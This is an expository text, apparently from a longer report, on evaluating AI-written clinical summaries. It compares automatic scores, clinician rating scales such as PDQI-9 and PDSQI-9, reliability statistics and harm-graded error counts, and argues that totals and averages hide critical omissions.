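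Deleting unsupported statements from a summary raises its score, and once the score is perfect, deleting supported statements doesn't lower it. Training a model on this score alone would therefore encourage it to write very little, because a summary that said only "Admitted with atrial fibrillation" would get a perfect score if the record supported it.

Checking the notes against the summary, instead of the summary against the notes, can help detect omissions. A question-answering program can generate questions from the notes and look for the answers in the summary. An entailment program can check whether the summary supports each sentence in the notes. The developer still needs a way to choose which facts belong in the summary.

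Nagar and colleagues handle fabrications and omissions in separate steps. Their system first removes statements that the source does not support, which can also remove important information by mistake. It then picks out key sentences from the source and uses vectors to compare each one with phrases in the summary. If no phrase is similar enough, it adds the sentence to the summary. In difficult cases, where earlier summaries had fabrications or omissions, doctors preferred this system's summaries six times as often as the previous best method's.

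But this step also depends on similarity. If a summary mentions that the patient was taking warfarin, the program might treat a sentence about stopping warfarin as already covered.

Schwartz and colleagues designed RadRef, a score that compares a report with the X-ray itself. One model estimates from the image how likely each of 69 possible findings is, and another records whether the report describes each finding as present, describes it as absent or leaves it out. The score gives more weight to findings that are relevant to why the patient had the X-ray. A report that leaves out a likely finding scores lower than it would have with that finding included, even if the radiologist's own report also left it out.

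In a test on 100 X-rays, RadRef had a correlation of 0.30 with radiologists' rankings of reports by omissions. The correlation between the two radiologists was only 0.39, so experts often disagreed about which report had missed more. Chest X-rays are also relatively easy to score this way, because a list of 69 findings covers much of what a report might need to mention. A similar list for hospital stays would have to include every drug a patient might take, what the team did with each drug and why.

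## Rating scales filled in by clinicians

Clinicians can judge a summary without a reference summary or a fixed list of findings. They read it, usually alongside the notes or transcript, and score qualities such as accuracy and completeness, often from 1 to 5. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a 2025 review by Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, covers 30 studies of AI-written clinical summaries. Of these, 20 used human reviewers and 14 described a rating scale.

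### The PDQI-9

The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, is one of the most widely used scales. It was designed to rate notes written by clinicians. The rater scores a note from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely") on each of nine attributes, for a maximum total of 45. Four attributes concern the content, which should be accurate, thorough, up to date and internally consistent. Three concern the writing, which should be succinct, comprehensible and organized. The other two are whether the note is useful and whether it is "synthesized", meaning that it shows an understanding of the patient's condition and of how to plan their care.

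Each attribute comes with a description of an ideal note. A thorough note, for example, covers every issue that matters to the patient. Raters must decide for themselves how many missing issues should lower a score from 5 to 4 or 3.

For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) filmed 49 visits to clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Two reviewers compared each clinician's note with the transcript and rated it on seven of the nine attributes. Average scores ranged from 3.7 for thoroughness to 4.6 for internal consistency, with accuracy at 4.0.

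The notes scored 3.7 for thoroughness, but only 15 of the 49 covered the medical issues the patient had raised, and 17 had no medication list. The reviewers came from fields such as sociology and psychology as well as medicine, so practicing doctors might have scored the notes differently.

### The PDSQI-9 for AI-written summaries

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes the PDSQI-9, a version of the scale for summaries written by language models. Its developers included doctors and data scientists at the University of Wisconsin and staff at Epic, which sells such summaries. They dropped "up to date" and "internally consistent" because other attributes already covered them. They replaced these with two new attributes, whether the summary cites the notes its facts come from and whether it contains stigmatizing language. Raters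 answer yes or no for stigmatizing language and score the other eight attributes on five-point scales.

The developers also defined every point on each scale. On the thoroughness scale, they separated "pertinent" omissions, which could directly affect a decision about the patient's care, from "potentially pertinent" ones, which are only useful to know. If a specialist asks the family doctor to arrange a bone density scan, leaving out the request is a pertinent omission. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, leaving out that fact is only potentially pertinent.

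| Thoroughness score | What the summary leaves out |
|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing pertinent or potentially pertinent |
| 4 | Some potentially pertinent facts |
| 3 | One pertinent fact |
| 2 | One pertinent fact and several potentially pertinent ones |
| 1 | More than one pertinent fact |

Raters judge accuracy by comparing the summary with the notes, so a summary loses no points for repeating a mistake that a doctor made in a note.

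The developers tested the scale on summaries of notes from 200 patients of the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics. Each rater took the role of a doctor seeing the patient for the first time, with three to five earlier notes to read. The notes for a typical patient were about 3,000 words long and the summary about 330. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote half of the summaries and two smaller models wrote the rest. The developers told the models to make mistakes in many of the summaries, including omissions and fabrications, to get a wide range of scores.

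After a training session and practice cases, seven physicians made 779 evaluations. Junior physicians took a median of 11 minutes to read the notes and the summary and fill in the scale, and senior physicians took 10.

### The reliability of one rater

The developers report a reliability of 0.867 for the PDSQI-9, measured as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between summaries rather than disagreement between raters. An ICC of 1 means the raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the scores contain no information about the summaries.

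The type of ICC they used, ICC(3,k), measures the reliability of the average score from k raters. Averaging cancels out much of the disagreement, because one rater may be too generous to a summary and another too harsh. If V is the variance due to real differences between summaries, and E is the variance due to disagreement, then:

Reliability of the average of k raters = V ÷ (V + E/k)

Reliability of one rater = V ÷ (V + E)

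The published figures for individual attributes come from five raters. If the overall ICC of 0.867 does too, setting V to 1 gives an E of 0.767, since 1 ÷ (1 + 0.767/5) = 0.867. The reliability of one rater is then 1 ÷ 1.767, or 0.57.

The developers also report Krippendorff's alpha, which divides the disagreement between raters by the disagreement expected from chance and subtracts the result from 1. It describes individual ratings, not averages, and its overall value was 0.575, almost the same as the calculated figure for one rater. The two measures are also close for most of the separate attributes:

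| Attribute | Average of five raters (ICC) | One rater (calculated from the ICC) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Succinct | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Thorough | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Organized | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Accurate | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Useful | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Synthesized | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Comprehensible | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

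Raters agreed most about citations and brevity. Accuracy and thoroughness matter more for safety, but raters agreed much less about them, partly because doctors differ over which missing facts are important. A hospital that has one doctor rate each summary should expect a reliability of about 0.4 for thoroughness, even though the published figure is 0.79.

Reliability would probably be even lower in ordinary use, because the deliberately bad summaries made the real differences between summaries larger than they would be among the outputs of one good system. If V were half as large and the raters disagreed as much as before, the overall reliability would fall to 0.77 for five raters and 0.39 for one. Raters also disagreed more about thoroughness when the notes were longer, and the notes from an average hospital stay in the Columbia records were about four times as long as those in this test.

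ICC(3,k) also ignores how strict each rater is, so it doesn't fall when one doctor always scores one point below another. But strictness matters if one doctor rates product A and another rates product B. Bentheim and colleagues had five physicians score the same 20 discharge summaries without joint training. The strictest gave an average of 74.8% and the most lenient 87.3%, so a product could score 12.5 percentage points higher if the most lenient physician rated it instead of the strictest.

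### AI summaries compared with experts' summaries

Raters can also compare two summaries of the same text, which makes their strictness less important. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, used this design in a study that a journal published in 2024. Ten physicians saw a source text with two summaries, one by a medical expert and one by GPT-4, in random order and without labels. They answered three questions on a five-point scale:

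- Which summary more completely captures important information?
- Which includes less false information?
- Which contains less unimportant information?

Five radiologists compared GPT-4's summaries of 100 radiology reports with experts' summaries. Five hospital doctors did the same for 100 patients' questions and 100 progress notes from intensive care. Overall, the physicians judged the two summaries equivalent in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-4's in 36% and preferred the expert's in 19%. GPT-4's biggest advantage was in completeness, although its summaries were about the same length as the experts'.

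The researchers also found invented information more often in the experts' summaries (12%) than in GPT-4's (5%). One physician noticed an invented urinary tract infection and assumed that the model had written it, but the expert had. For 71 pairs in which one summary was more complete or correct, physicians also judged what could happen if a clinician used the worse one. They saw slightly more potential for harm in the experts' summaries.

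This is good evidence that a 2023 model could match experts at short summaries. But the tasks were much easier than writing a brief hospital course. Radiology reports in the three collections averaged between 52 and 160 tokens (words or parts of words). For patients' questions, the model had to condense each one into 15 words or fewer. The progress notes were the longest texts, at about 1,000 tokens, and the model turned each into a list of three to seven problems. The researchers left consultation transcripts out of the comparison because they were too long for the physicians to read.

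Bednarczyk and colleagues open their review by questioning the claim that language models outperform experts, citing this study's design and evaluation. They criticize the field for relying on a few public datasets, especially intensive care records from one Boston hospital, and on summaries of single documents, and both criticisms apply to this study. They also doubt that radiologists need software to write the conclusions of their reports, one of the study's three tasks.

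There are other reasons for caution. Radiologists had written their summaries during routine care, and some referred to earlier scans that GPT-4 had not seen. Van Veen and colleagues told the raters to disregard those references, which was fair to the model but ignored information that could help the next doctor. All ten raters were also co-authors of the paper, although they did not know whether a radiologist or GPT-4 had written each summary.

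The study was still more careful than most. Of the 30 studies in the review, 20 used human reviewers. Fourteen of those 20 did not report hiding the source of the summaries from the reviewers, and only four reported how well the reviewers agreed. This study was also the only one of the 30 that assessed risks to patients.

Agreement between raters was modest. The ICC of completeness ratings, for the average of five raters, was 0.45 for radiology reports, 0.67 for patients' questions and 0.77 for progress notes. By the formula above, one rater's reliability would be 0.14, 0.29 and 0.40. The radiologists all favoured GPT-4 on completeness, but their preferences ranged from 0.8 to 4.7 on a scale where 10 is the strongest preference.

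The researchers also compared the physicians' answers with four automatic scores and found correlations of only about 0.2. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated most strongly with completeness, while BERTScore, which compares meaning, and MEDCON, which compares medical concepts, correlated most strongly with correctness.

The automatic scores measured how similar GPT-4's summary was to the expert's, while the physicians judged which was better. The researchers therefore tested whether low similarity went with strong preferences in either direction. A summary with low similarity would fit this pattern whether physicians found it much better or much worse than the expert's, so even a high correlation would not have shown that summaries with more overlap were better.

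### Discharge summaries at a Dutch hospital

Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested a harder task at a university hospital in Groningen. They took 292 discharge summaries that doctors in 16 departments had written during one week in April 2025. Epic's software used GPT-4o to write an account of each hospital stay from the patient's notes, and nobody edited the result.

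Two clinicians from a group of eight rated each pair, without knowing which summary the model had written. They scored completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5 and said whether they would trust the summary for routine clinical use. They received written instructions but had no session to practice and compare their scores.

| | Model's summaries | Doctors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
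| Correctness (median) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total out of 15 (median) | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Trusted by both raters | 249 (85.3%) | 279 (95.5%) |
| Trusted by neither rater | 9 (3.1%) | 0 |

The model's summaries were less complete and more concise than the doctors'. Length probably explains part of both differences, since the model's summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' averaged 204. Raters also trusted the model's summaries less. None of these differences was visible in the total score. The researchers point out that some raters may have recognized the model's style and trusted it less for that reason. Missing information is an equally plausible cause.

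Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked part of the clinical course, nine lacked part of the management plan and five lacked details of medication. The researchers did not analyse omissions in the other summaries. A summary that omitted only one stopped drug might have scored 4 and been excluded from this analysis.

The raters also did not have the patients' records. They could compare the two summaries in a pair, but if both left out a drug change, they had no way to tell. They reported no fabrications, but they could not check any statement against the notes. Mehri and colleagues reply that GPs usually read discharge summaries without the full record too. That is a good reason to ask raters whether a summary is clear and seems trustworthy, but it doesn't help them find missing facts.

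### When almost every summary gets a high score

The Dutch researchers measured agreement using Gwet's AC2, which was 0.87 for the model's total scores and 0.85 for the doctors'. AC2 measures something different from the PDSQI-9's ICC, although the figures look similar. It can be high simply because nearly every summary gets nearly full marks.

The answers about trust show how this happens. Both raters trusted the doctors' summary in 279 of 292 cases, or 96%. In the other 13, one rater trusted the summary and the other did not, so they never agreed that a summary was untrustworthy. These counts give an AC2 of 0.95 and a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.02.

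Alpha is near zero because two raters who each rejected a few summaries at random would have agreed just as often. AC2 uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement than alpha does when almost all the answers are the same. At least one rater rejected 43 of the model's summaries, and both rejected only nine of those, which gives an alpha of about 0.28.

A hospital can rely on the high agreement to judge whether most summaries are acceptable. Alpha is more informative for finding the few unsafe ones, and it shows that a second rater would often have disagreed about which summaries to reject.

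In October 2026, Bentheim and colleagues published a 12-item instrument that condenses 43 criteria from earlier research on what recipients want from a discharge summary. Overall, alpha was 0.45 and AC2 was 0.76. For language and clarity, where most summaries scored well, alpha was 0.02 and AC2 was 0.88. The researchers say that nobody has yet tested how reliable the instrument is when only one person uses it, and they advise against using it for high-stakes comparisons.

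### How a total can hide a critical omission

Suppose two AI systems summarize Ruth Ellery's stay. The first summary is excellent, except that it doesn't mention that the team stopped her ibuprofen. The second is complete, but it repeats itself and lists events in the same order as the notes. Under the PDSQI-9's definitions, a rater could score them like this:

| Attribute | Ibuprofen change missing | Complete but untidy |
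|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 3 | 5 |
| Organized | 5 | 3 |
| Succinct | 5 | 3 |
| Five other attributes | 25 | 25 |
| Total out of 40 | 38 | 36 |

The summary that could put Ruth back in hospital gets the higher total. It would still be ahead if the rater also took a point off its usefulness score. Averaging makes the problem even harder to see. If five summaries in 100 each lost two points for an omission like this, the system's average would fall by only 0.1 out of 40.

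Weighting the items can help, but only if the weights reflect how dangerous an error in each item would be. In the instrument from Bentheim and colleagues, raters give each item 0 to 4 points. Each item's weight is the average importance that doctors gave it in an earlier survey, divided by the standard deviation of their answers, so items that doctors agreed about count for more. Discharge diagnoses make up 16.0% of the maximum score. Medication makes up 8.2%, less than the 14.8% for spelling, grammar and language together. A summary that got zero for medication and full marks for everything else would score 91.8%, well above the median of 78.5% for the real summaries in the study.

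A test of commercial AI scribes shows the same problem in practice. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven products. A doctor listened to the recording, could consult the transcript, and rated each note on the PDQI-10. This version of the PDQI-9, adapted for scribes, has ten attributes and a maximum score of 50.

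Five of the seven products had a median score of at least 45.5. A note with the lowest mark on one attribute and full marks on the other nine would score 46, so a total that high does not rule out a serious failure.

The researchers also compared the same notes with the transcripts and listed every error. Every product made errors. Omissions made up 83.8% of the total, and the median number per consultation ranged from one to six, depending on the product. The omitted facts included details of medication, family history and smoking. The notes also contained invented diagnoses and recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker.

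Four doctors then graded how serious each error was. Only 5.3% of omissions were serious enough to delay a diagnosis, affect treatment or have worse consequences, compared with 18.8% of fabrications. But there were so many omissions that they accounted for 60% of the serious errors.

The PDQI-10 total was only weakly related to the combined seriousness of a note's errors. The notes mostly lost points for being wordy or badly organized. One product got 1 out of 5 for organization because it repeated the medication plan and discussed a rash separately from the heart condition, even though apixaban, the drug for that condition, was the suspected cause of the rash. The low mark was deserved, since such a note would frustrate readers and they might miss the connection. But a purchaser who saw only the total could not tell whether a product had lost points for repeating a drug or for leaving one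 out.

### What rating scales do well

Rating scales cover qualities that word overlap and lists of errors miss. One scribe wrote a repetitive 534-word note about a skin rash. Even if every fact in it was correct, a busy doctor would have trouble using it. Raters who have the source record can also give credit for true facts that a reference summary lacks.

Scores on the PDSQI-9 clearly separated the best summaries from the deliberately bad ones, although the two groups were designed to differ widely in quality. Summaries of longer notes also tended to be rated less thorough, with a correlation of −0.31. This pattern would help a hospital decide which patients' summaries need the most careful checking.

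A doctor who takes about ten minutes per summary could rate 100 summaries in around 17 hours, if the notes were as short as those in the test. Some developers now save this time by having an LLM judge fill in the PDSQI-9 instead.

Scales are most useful for safety when developers report each attribute separately. In the scribe study, the accuracy score alone tracked the seriousness of errors better than the total did. At the Dutch hospital, the completeness score showed a weakness that was not visible in the total, and the researchers used the lowest scores to find 20 summaries that needed a closer look.

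On the PDSQI-9, a thoroughness score of 3 or below always means that the rater found at least one pertinent omission, so a developer can simply report the share of summaries that scored 3 or below. In the example of five omissions in 100 summaries, that share would be 5%, which is much easier to notice than a drop of 0.1 in the average total. By the formula above, having more people rate each summary raises the reliability of the thoroughness score from 0.43 with one rater to 0.61 with two and 0.70 with three.

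## Marking each error and grading its possible harm

Clinicians can also list every error in a summary and judge how much harm each could do. This takes longer than using a rating scale, but a hospital learns which facts the software gets wrong, how often, and whether the mistakes could hurt someone.

### How reviewers find and grade errors

To check Ruth Ellery's discharge summary this way, a reviewer first reads her source record, then compares each sentence of the summary with it and marks any fabrication or distortion.

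Next they go through the record and mark each relevant fact that the summary leaves out, such as the decision to stop her ibuprofen. This pass is harder because the record is much longer and the reviewers have to decide whether each fact belonged in the summary.

Finally, the reviewer grades the severity of each error. Some groups use two levels, major and minor. Others use a longer scale, and some also estimate how likely the error is.

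Reviewers who mark errors, as the GPs did after correcting their consultation notes, have to say what is missing from a summary rather than just give it 4 out of 5 for completeness. A colleague can then check each entry, and a developer can look for the cause.

### Errors in 450 consultation notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 notes, nearly all written by GPT-4, a 2023 model. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and methods, each on 25 consultations, mostly from the PriMock57 collection. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

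The doctors marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected.

| | Fabrications and distortions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an error | 191 | 1,712 |
| Share of sentences checked | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
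| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The fabrication percentage is a share of note sentences, while the omission percentage is a share of transcript sentences, because an omitted fact appears only in the transcript. The average consultation had about 110 sentences in its transcript and 29 in its note. Many transcript sentences are greetings, repetitions or small talk that no note needs to include, so the share of relevant facts that the notes left out must be higher than 3.45%.

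Omissions were nine times as common as fabrications per note, although their rates, 3.45% and 1.47%, differ by only a little over a factor of two. The per-note comparison is also rough, because a patient may take three sentences to describe one allergy.

Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a fabrication was more likely to be major than an omission was. But the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications, so a hospital that concentrated on fabrications would miss most of the errors that could change a patient's care.

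The totals also combine results from good and bad prompts and include one set of notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, so neither percentage is the error rate of a finished product. The clinicians' notes had slightly more fabrications than the model's but fewer omissions.

Error marking was most useful for comparing the prompts. One prompt produced 24 major omissions in 25 notes. A later version, which told the model to record drug allergies, include important negative findings, and list each medicine with its dose, frequency and reason, produced 10. The researchers changed several instructions at once, so they can't attribute the improvement to any one of them. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note made the results worse, with 47 major omissions and 25 major fabrications.

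Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts made fewer errors than human note-takers. They compare their results with a study in which GPs corrected PriMock57 notes and found about four omissions in each consulting doctor's note. But the doctors' figure covers all omissions, while the software's covers only major ones. With minor omissions included, the improved prompt left out 84 sentences in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, close to the doctors' 3.9. The best prompt for structured notes left out 2.2 per note. The GPs also counted omissions differently, which further weakens the claim that the software beat human doctors.

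### A grid for severity and likelihood

Asgari and colleagues then assessed the major errors with a method from the safety testing of medical devices. A grid combines how bad the consequence could be with how often the error occurs. There are five levels of consequence:

| Consequence | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Minor | One patient has a minor injury and soon recovers, or suffers inconvenience |
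| Significant | One patient has a minor injury that takes longer to heal |
| Considerable | One patient has a severe injury but should recover in the short term |
| Major | One patient dies or has a permanent, life-changing injury |
| Catastrophic | Several patients die or have such injuries |

Harm to several patients generally raises the level by one. This matters for software because a faulty prompt can cause the same omission in many patients' notes.

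Likelihood also has five levels. It is "very low" if the error occurs in under 1% of notes, "low" up to 10%, "medium" up to 60%, "high" up to 90% and "very high" above that. If Ruth's summary left out the ibuprofen change and she had another bleed but recovered, the consequence would be "considerable". If one note in 25 had an omission like this, its likelihood would be 4%, or "low". An error that is both severe and common gets the highest risk score.

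The grid keeps a rare but fatal error from being lost among hundreds of trivial ones, but 25 notes are too few to estimate how likely rare errors are. One occurrence in 25 notes is a rate of 4%, so an error can be graded "very low" only if the reviewers never saw it. An error they never saw could still affect up to 11% of notes, at the usual 95% confidence level. The same limit applies to major omissions with the structured-note prompt, which had none in its 25 notes.

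### Emergency department summaries

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) used real records from 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 each summarized the doctor's note from every visit, and two emergency medicine residents checked every summary against the note.

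| Summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33% | 10% |
| At least one omission | 47% | 50% |
| At least one fabrication | 42% | 64% |
| At least one distortion | 10% | 36% |

These figures look far worse than the 1.47% in the scribe company's study, although both groups used versions of GPT-4 from June 2023. Most of the gap comes from the different units of measurement. GPT-4's 100 emergency summaries contained 58 fabrications and distortions, or 0.58 per summary, compared with 0.42 per consultation note. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A buyer can't compare such figures without knowing whether each is a percentage of sentences or of summaries.

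The test itself also caused some of GPT-4's fabrications. UCSF had removed identifying details from the notes, sometimes along with clinical information, and in 15 cases the model filled a gap with a guess. In others it added standard advice about when to return to hospital, which was often appropriate but was not in the note. When the researchers excluded these kinds of error, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

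One senior emergency physician then graded the harm that each of GPT-4's errors could cause. The scale came from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which designed it for harm that has already happened. The researchers adapted it to potential harm:

- 0: none
- 1: distress or inconvenience
- 2: additional treatment
- 3: temporary harm
- 4: permanent harm
- 5: lifelong injury or disfigurement
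- 6: severe permanent harm
- 7: death

The average harm score was 0.57, with omissions averaging 0.67 and fabrications 0.42. Only three errors scored 4 or more. One summary left out that the team had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and another omitted a patient's measured eye pressure. The worst error, which scored 6, was a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke" in a patient who had a migraine. The model had made this up to fill a redacted part of the note, so it might not have made the same mistake with the full record.

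### Discharge summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and by doctors

A hospital also needs to know how many errors its doctors make. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues, 2024; published in a medical journal in 2025) compared doctors' summaries with those written by GPT-4 Turbo, a late-2023 model. For 100 UCSF hospital stays of three to six days, the model wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from the patient's notes.

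Twenty-two senior physicians took part without knowing which narratives the model had written. For each stay, two hospital doctors independently checked both narratives against all the notes and marked the errors. They graded each error, and each narrative as a whole, on the same 0-to-7 scale. A third doctor merged the two lists and averaged the harm scores of errors that both reviewers had found. Primary care and nursing facility doctors helped rate overall quality.

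| | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per narrative | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Distortions per narrative | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Fabrications per narrative | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Average harm per error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Errors scoring 4 or more | 6 | 5 |
| Harm of the narrative as a whole (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |

The model's and the doctors' narratives received almost the same overall quality ratings, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the model's narratives had twice as many omissions, which a hospital that collected only the overall rating would have missed. The comprehensiveness ratings did show a gap, at 3.72 for the model and 4.13 for the doctors. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR correlated only weakly with the reviewers' ratings.

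The doctors' fabrications may include true facts that they knew but that were missing from the notes. The reviewers may also have recognized that doctors wrote some of the narratives, because the doctors' narratives used more abbreviations and contained more redacted details.

Of the 11 errors that could cause permanent harm, 10 were omissions. The average omission also scored higher than the average fabrication, at 1.65 against 1.00 for the model. The scribe company, by contrast, found that fabrications were more often major than omissions. This is probably because Asgari and colleagues had reviewers check the transcript sentence by sentence, which turns up many trivial omissions and lowers the share that are major. Still, most of the serious errors in all three studies were omissions.

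### Errors about medicines, diagnoses and reasons

Most studies don't report harm separately for each kind of fact, but their examples show what goes wrong. The emergency study quotes many of its reviewers' comments. Verma, Bains and colleagues give more examples in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (July 2026), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) wrote notes from five simulated intensive care ward rounds.

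| | Left out | Wrong or invented |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Emergency: that a patient was taking antibiotics; another's use of estrogen. Intensive care: an order to continue oxycodone, a strong painkiller | Emergency: a nitroglycerin spray that the patient never received; a plan to continue all medicines as prescribed |
| Diagnoses | Emergency: a known blood clot in the lung. Intensive care: a bacterial infection of the blood | Emergency: a stroke instead of a migraine |
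| Reasons and causes | Intensive care: why the team was stopping morphine; why they suspected a blood clot in the lung | Emergency: a headache blamed on earlier surgery. Intensive care: anemia blamed on critical illness |

If a doctor had told the patient to stop one of their medicines, the invented plan to continue all of them would reverse that decision, even though it may look harmless because it is standard advice. This error resembles what Asgari and colleagues call a negation, where the note contradicts what someone said in the consultation. Negations made up 30% of the 191 faulty sentences in their study and mostly appeared in the plan section, where the next clinician looks for instructions.

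In the morphine example, the team was stopping the drug because of the patient's age and worsening kidney function. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary correctly stated the decision but left out the reasons. A doctor who later saw the patient in pain could restart morphine without realizing that the kidneys might not clear it.

Asgari and colleagues also classed 20 of the faulty sentences as errors of causality, meaning that GPT-4 gave a cause for a condition without support from the transcript.

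In the intensive care study, three doctors graded the errors on an adapted version of the same harm scale. The average grade was 0.61 for the older model and 0.53 for the newer one. Only one of the older model's errors scored 2 or more, and none of the newer model's did. The older model's notes left out the blood infection, the reason for stopping morphine and the reason for suspecting a clot, so at least two of these omissions scored below 2. Other doctors might have graded them more severely.

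The newer model omitted 9% of the facts the doctors had listed, compared with 22% for the older one. But its notes were twice as long, and unsupported statements rose from 1.3% to 3.9%.

### The London trial

A larger comparison, reported in November 2026, favored the model. *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026) studied real hospital stays in London, 1,294 of them according to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*. GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, summarized half of the stays, and the other half kept the clinician's original summary. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged them without knowing the source. They would have signed off 92% of the model's summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'.

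Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that 26.2% of the model's summaries had a harm score of 3 or more for missing or incorrect information in the clinical summary, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the plan and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

This is good evidence that a model's drafts can be safer than the summaries clinicians write under everyday pressure. But about a quarter of the drafts reached the higher harm scores, which is much less reassuring. Yesil's account doesn't describe each point on the scale, so a score of 3 in London may not mean the same as a 3 in San Francisco.

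The London doctors also graded sections of a summary, not individual errors. Goldsmith (2026) describes the pilot, which used GPT-4, in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. Reviewers recorded on a form how clinically significant any missing or wrong content was, taking about ten minutes per case. In three of the nine final test cases, they said they would need to ask the treating team for information that the notes lacked. A reviewer who has only the notes can't mark such facts as missing from the summary.

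Researchers at Stanford tested a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) in live use for ten weeks. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that its summaries also had low potential for harm.

### Low average harm and rare severe errors

One bad error can harm a patient but barely change the average harm across all errors. Researchers often cite a low average as a sign that summaries are safe, but it shows only that most errors are trivial.

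The harm scores for GPT-4's 122 errors in the emergency study total about 70 points, including 14 from the three severe errors. Without those three, the average score per error would have been 0.47 instead of 0.57. Extra harmless errors can make a system look safer by lowering this average. If a summary has one error that scores 6 and nine that score 0, the average is 0.6. Adding nine more harmless errors lowers it to 0.32, although the summary is now worse and just as dangerous.

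The discharge study shows the same problem. Errors in the model's narratives were, on average, as harmful as those in the doctors', but the model made 60% more of them. When reviewers graded each narrative as a whole, the model's narratives scored more than twice as high for harm. A hospital would learn more from the number of severe errors per 100 summaries than from the average harm per error.

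Even that number is uncertain in a small study. If the three severe errors in the emergency study were in three different summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. In the discharge study, the model made six severe errors and the doctors made five. With so few errors, the model's true rate could be anywhere from a third of the doctors' rate to five times as high. The researchers also excluded stays longer than six days, partly to limit how much the reviewers had to read, and long stays give a model more to leave out.

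Harm scores are also predictions, because none of these reviewers knew what happened to the patients. The scale lists possible outcomes but doesn't include how probable they have to be. If Ruth's summary left out the ibuprofen change, one reviewer might score the omission 7 because a second bleed could kill her, while another might score it 2 because she would more likely need treatment and recover. A third might expect her GP to notice. In the discharge study, averaging two reviewers' scores could also move an error below the threshold for permanent harm, as when a 5 and a 2 became 3.5.

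The three doctors in the intensive care study agreed closely on severity, with a score of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But two of them had written the list of facts and helped develop the prompt. Doctors who agree can also be wrong about the harm an error would cause. Checking their predictions would mean following patients after discharge, as Klepacz and colleagues did when they traced GP practices' missed tasks through to readmissions.

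All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. Rarer severe errors are harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 1,000 contains a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At ten minutes per summary, as in the London pilot, this would take 500 hours.

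## Why clinicians disagree about omissions, and the use of checklists

Error counts are only useful if different reviewers find roughly the same errors. Moramarco and colleagues had five GPs list the errors in the same 285 consultation notes, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Alpha was 0.541 for the number of incorrect statements in each note and only 0.374 for the number of omissions. Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, treats 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value.

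### What the agreement figures measure

Alpha compares the disagreement between reviewers with the disagreement expected from chance. For counts, it measures both by squared differences.

Suppose one GP counts 2, 4 and 6 omissions in three notes, and another counts 4, 6 and 8. Both rank the notes in the same order, but the second GP always finds two more omissions. The average squared difference between their counts for the same note is 4, and the average across all pairs of the six counts is 8.8. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/8.8, or 0.55. A consistent difference in strictness is enough to bring alpha below Krippendorff's limit.

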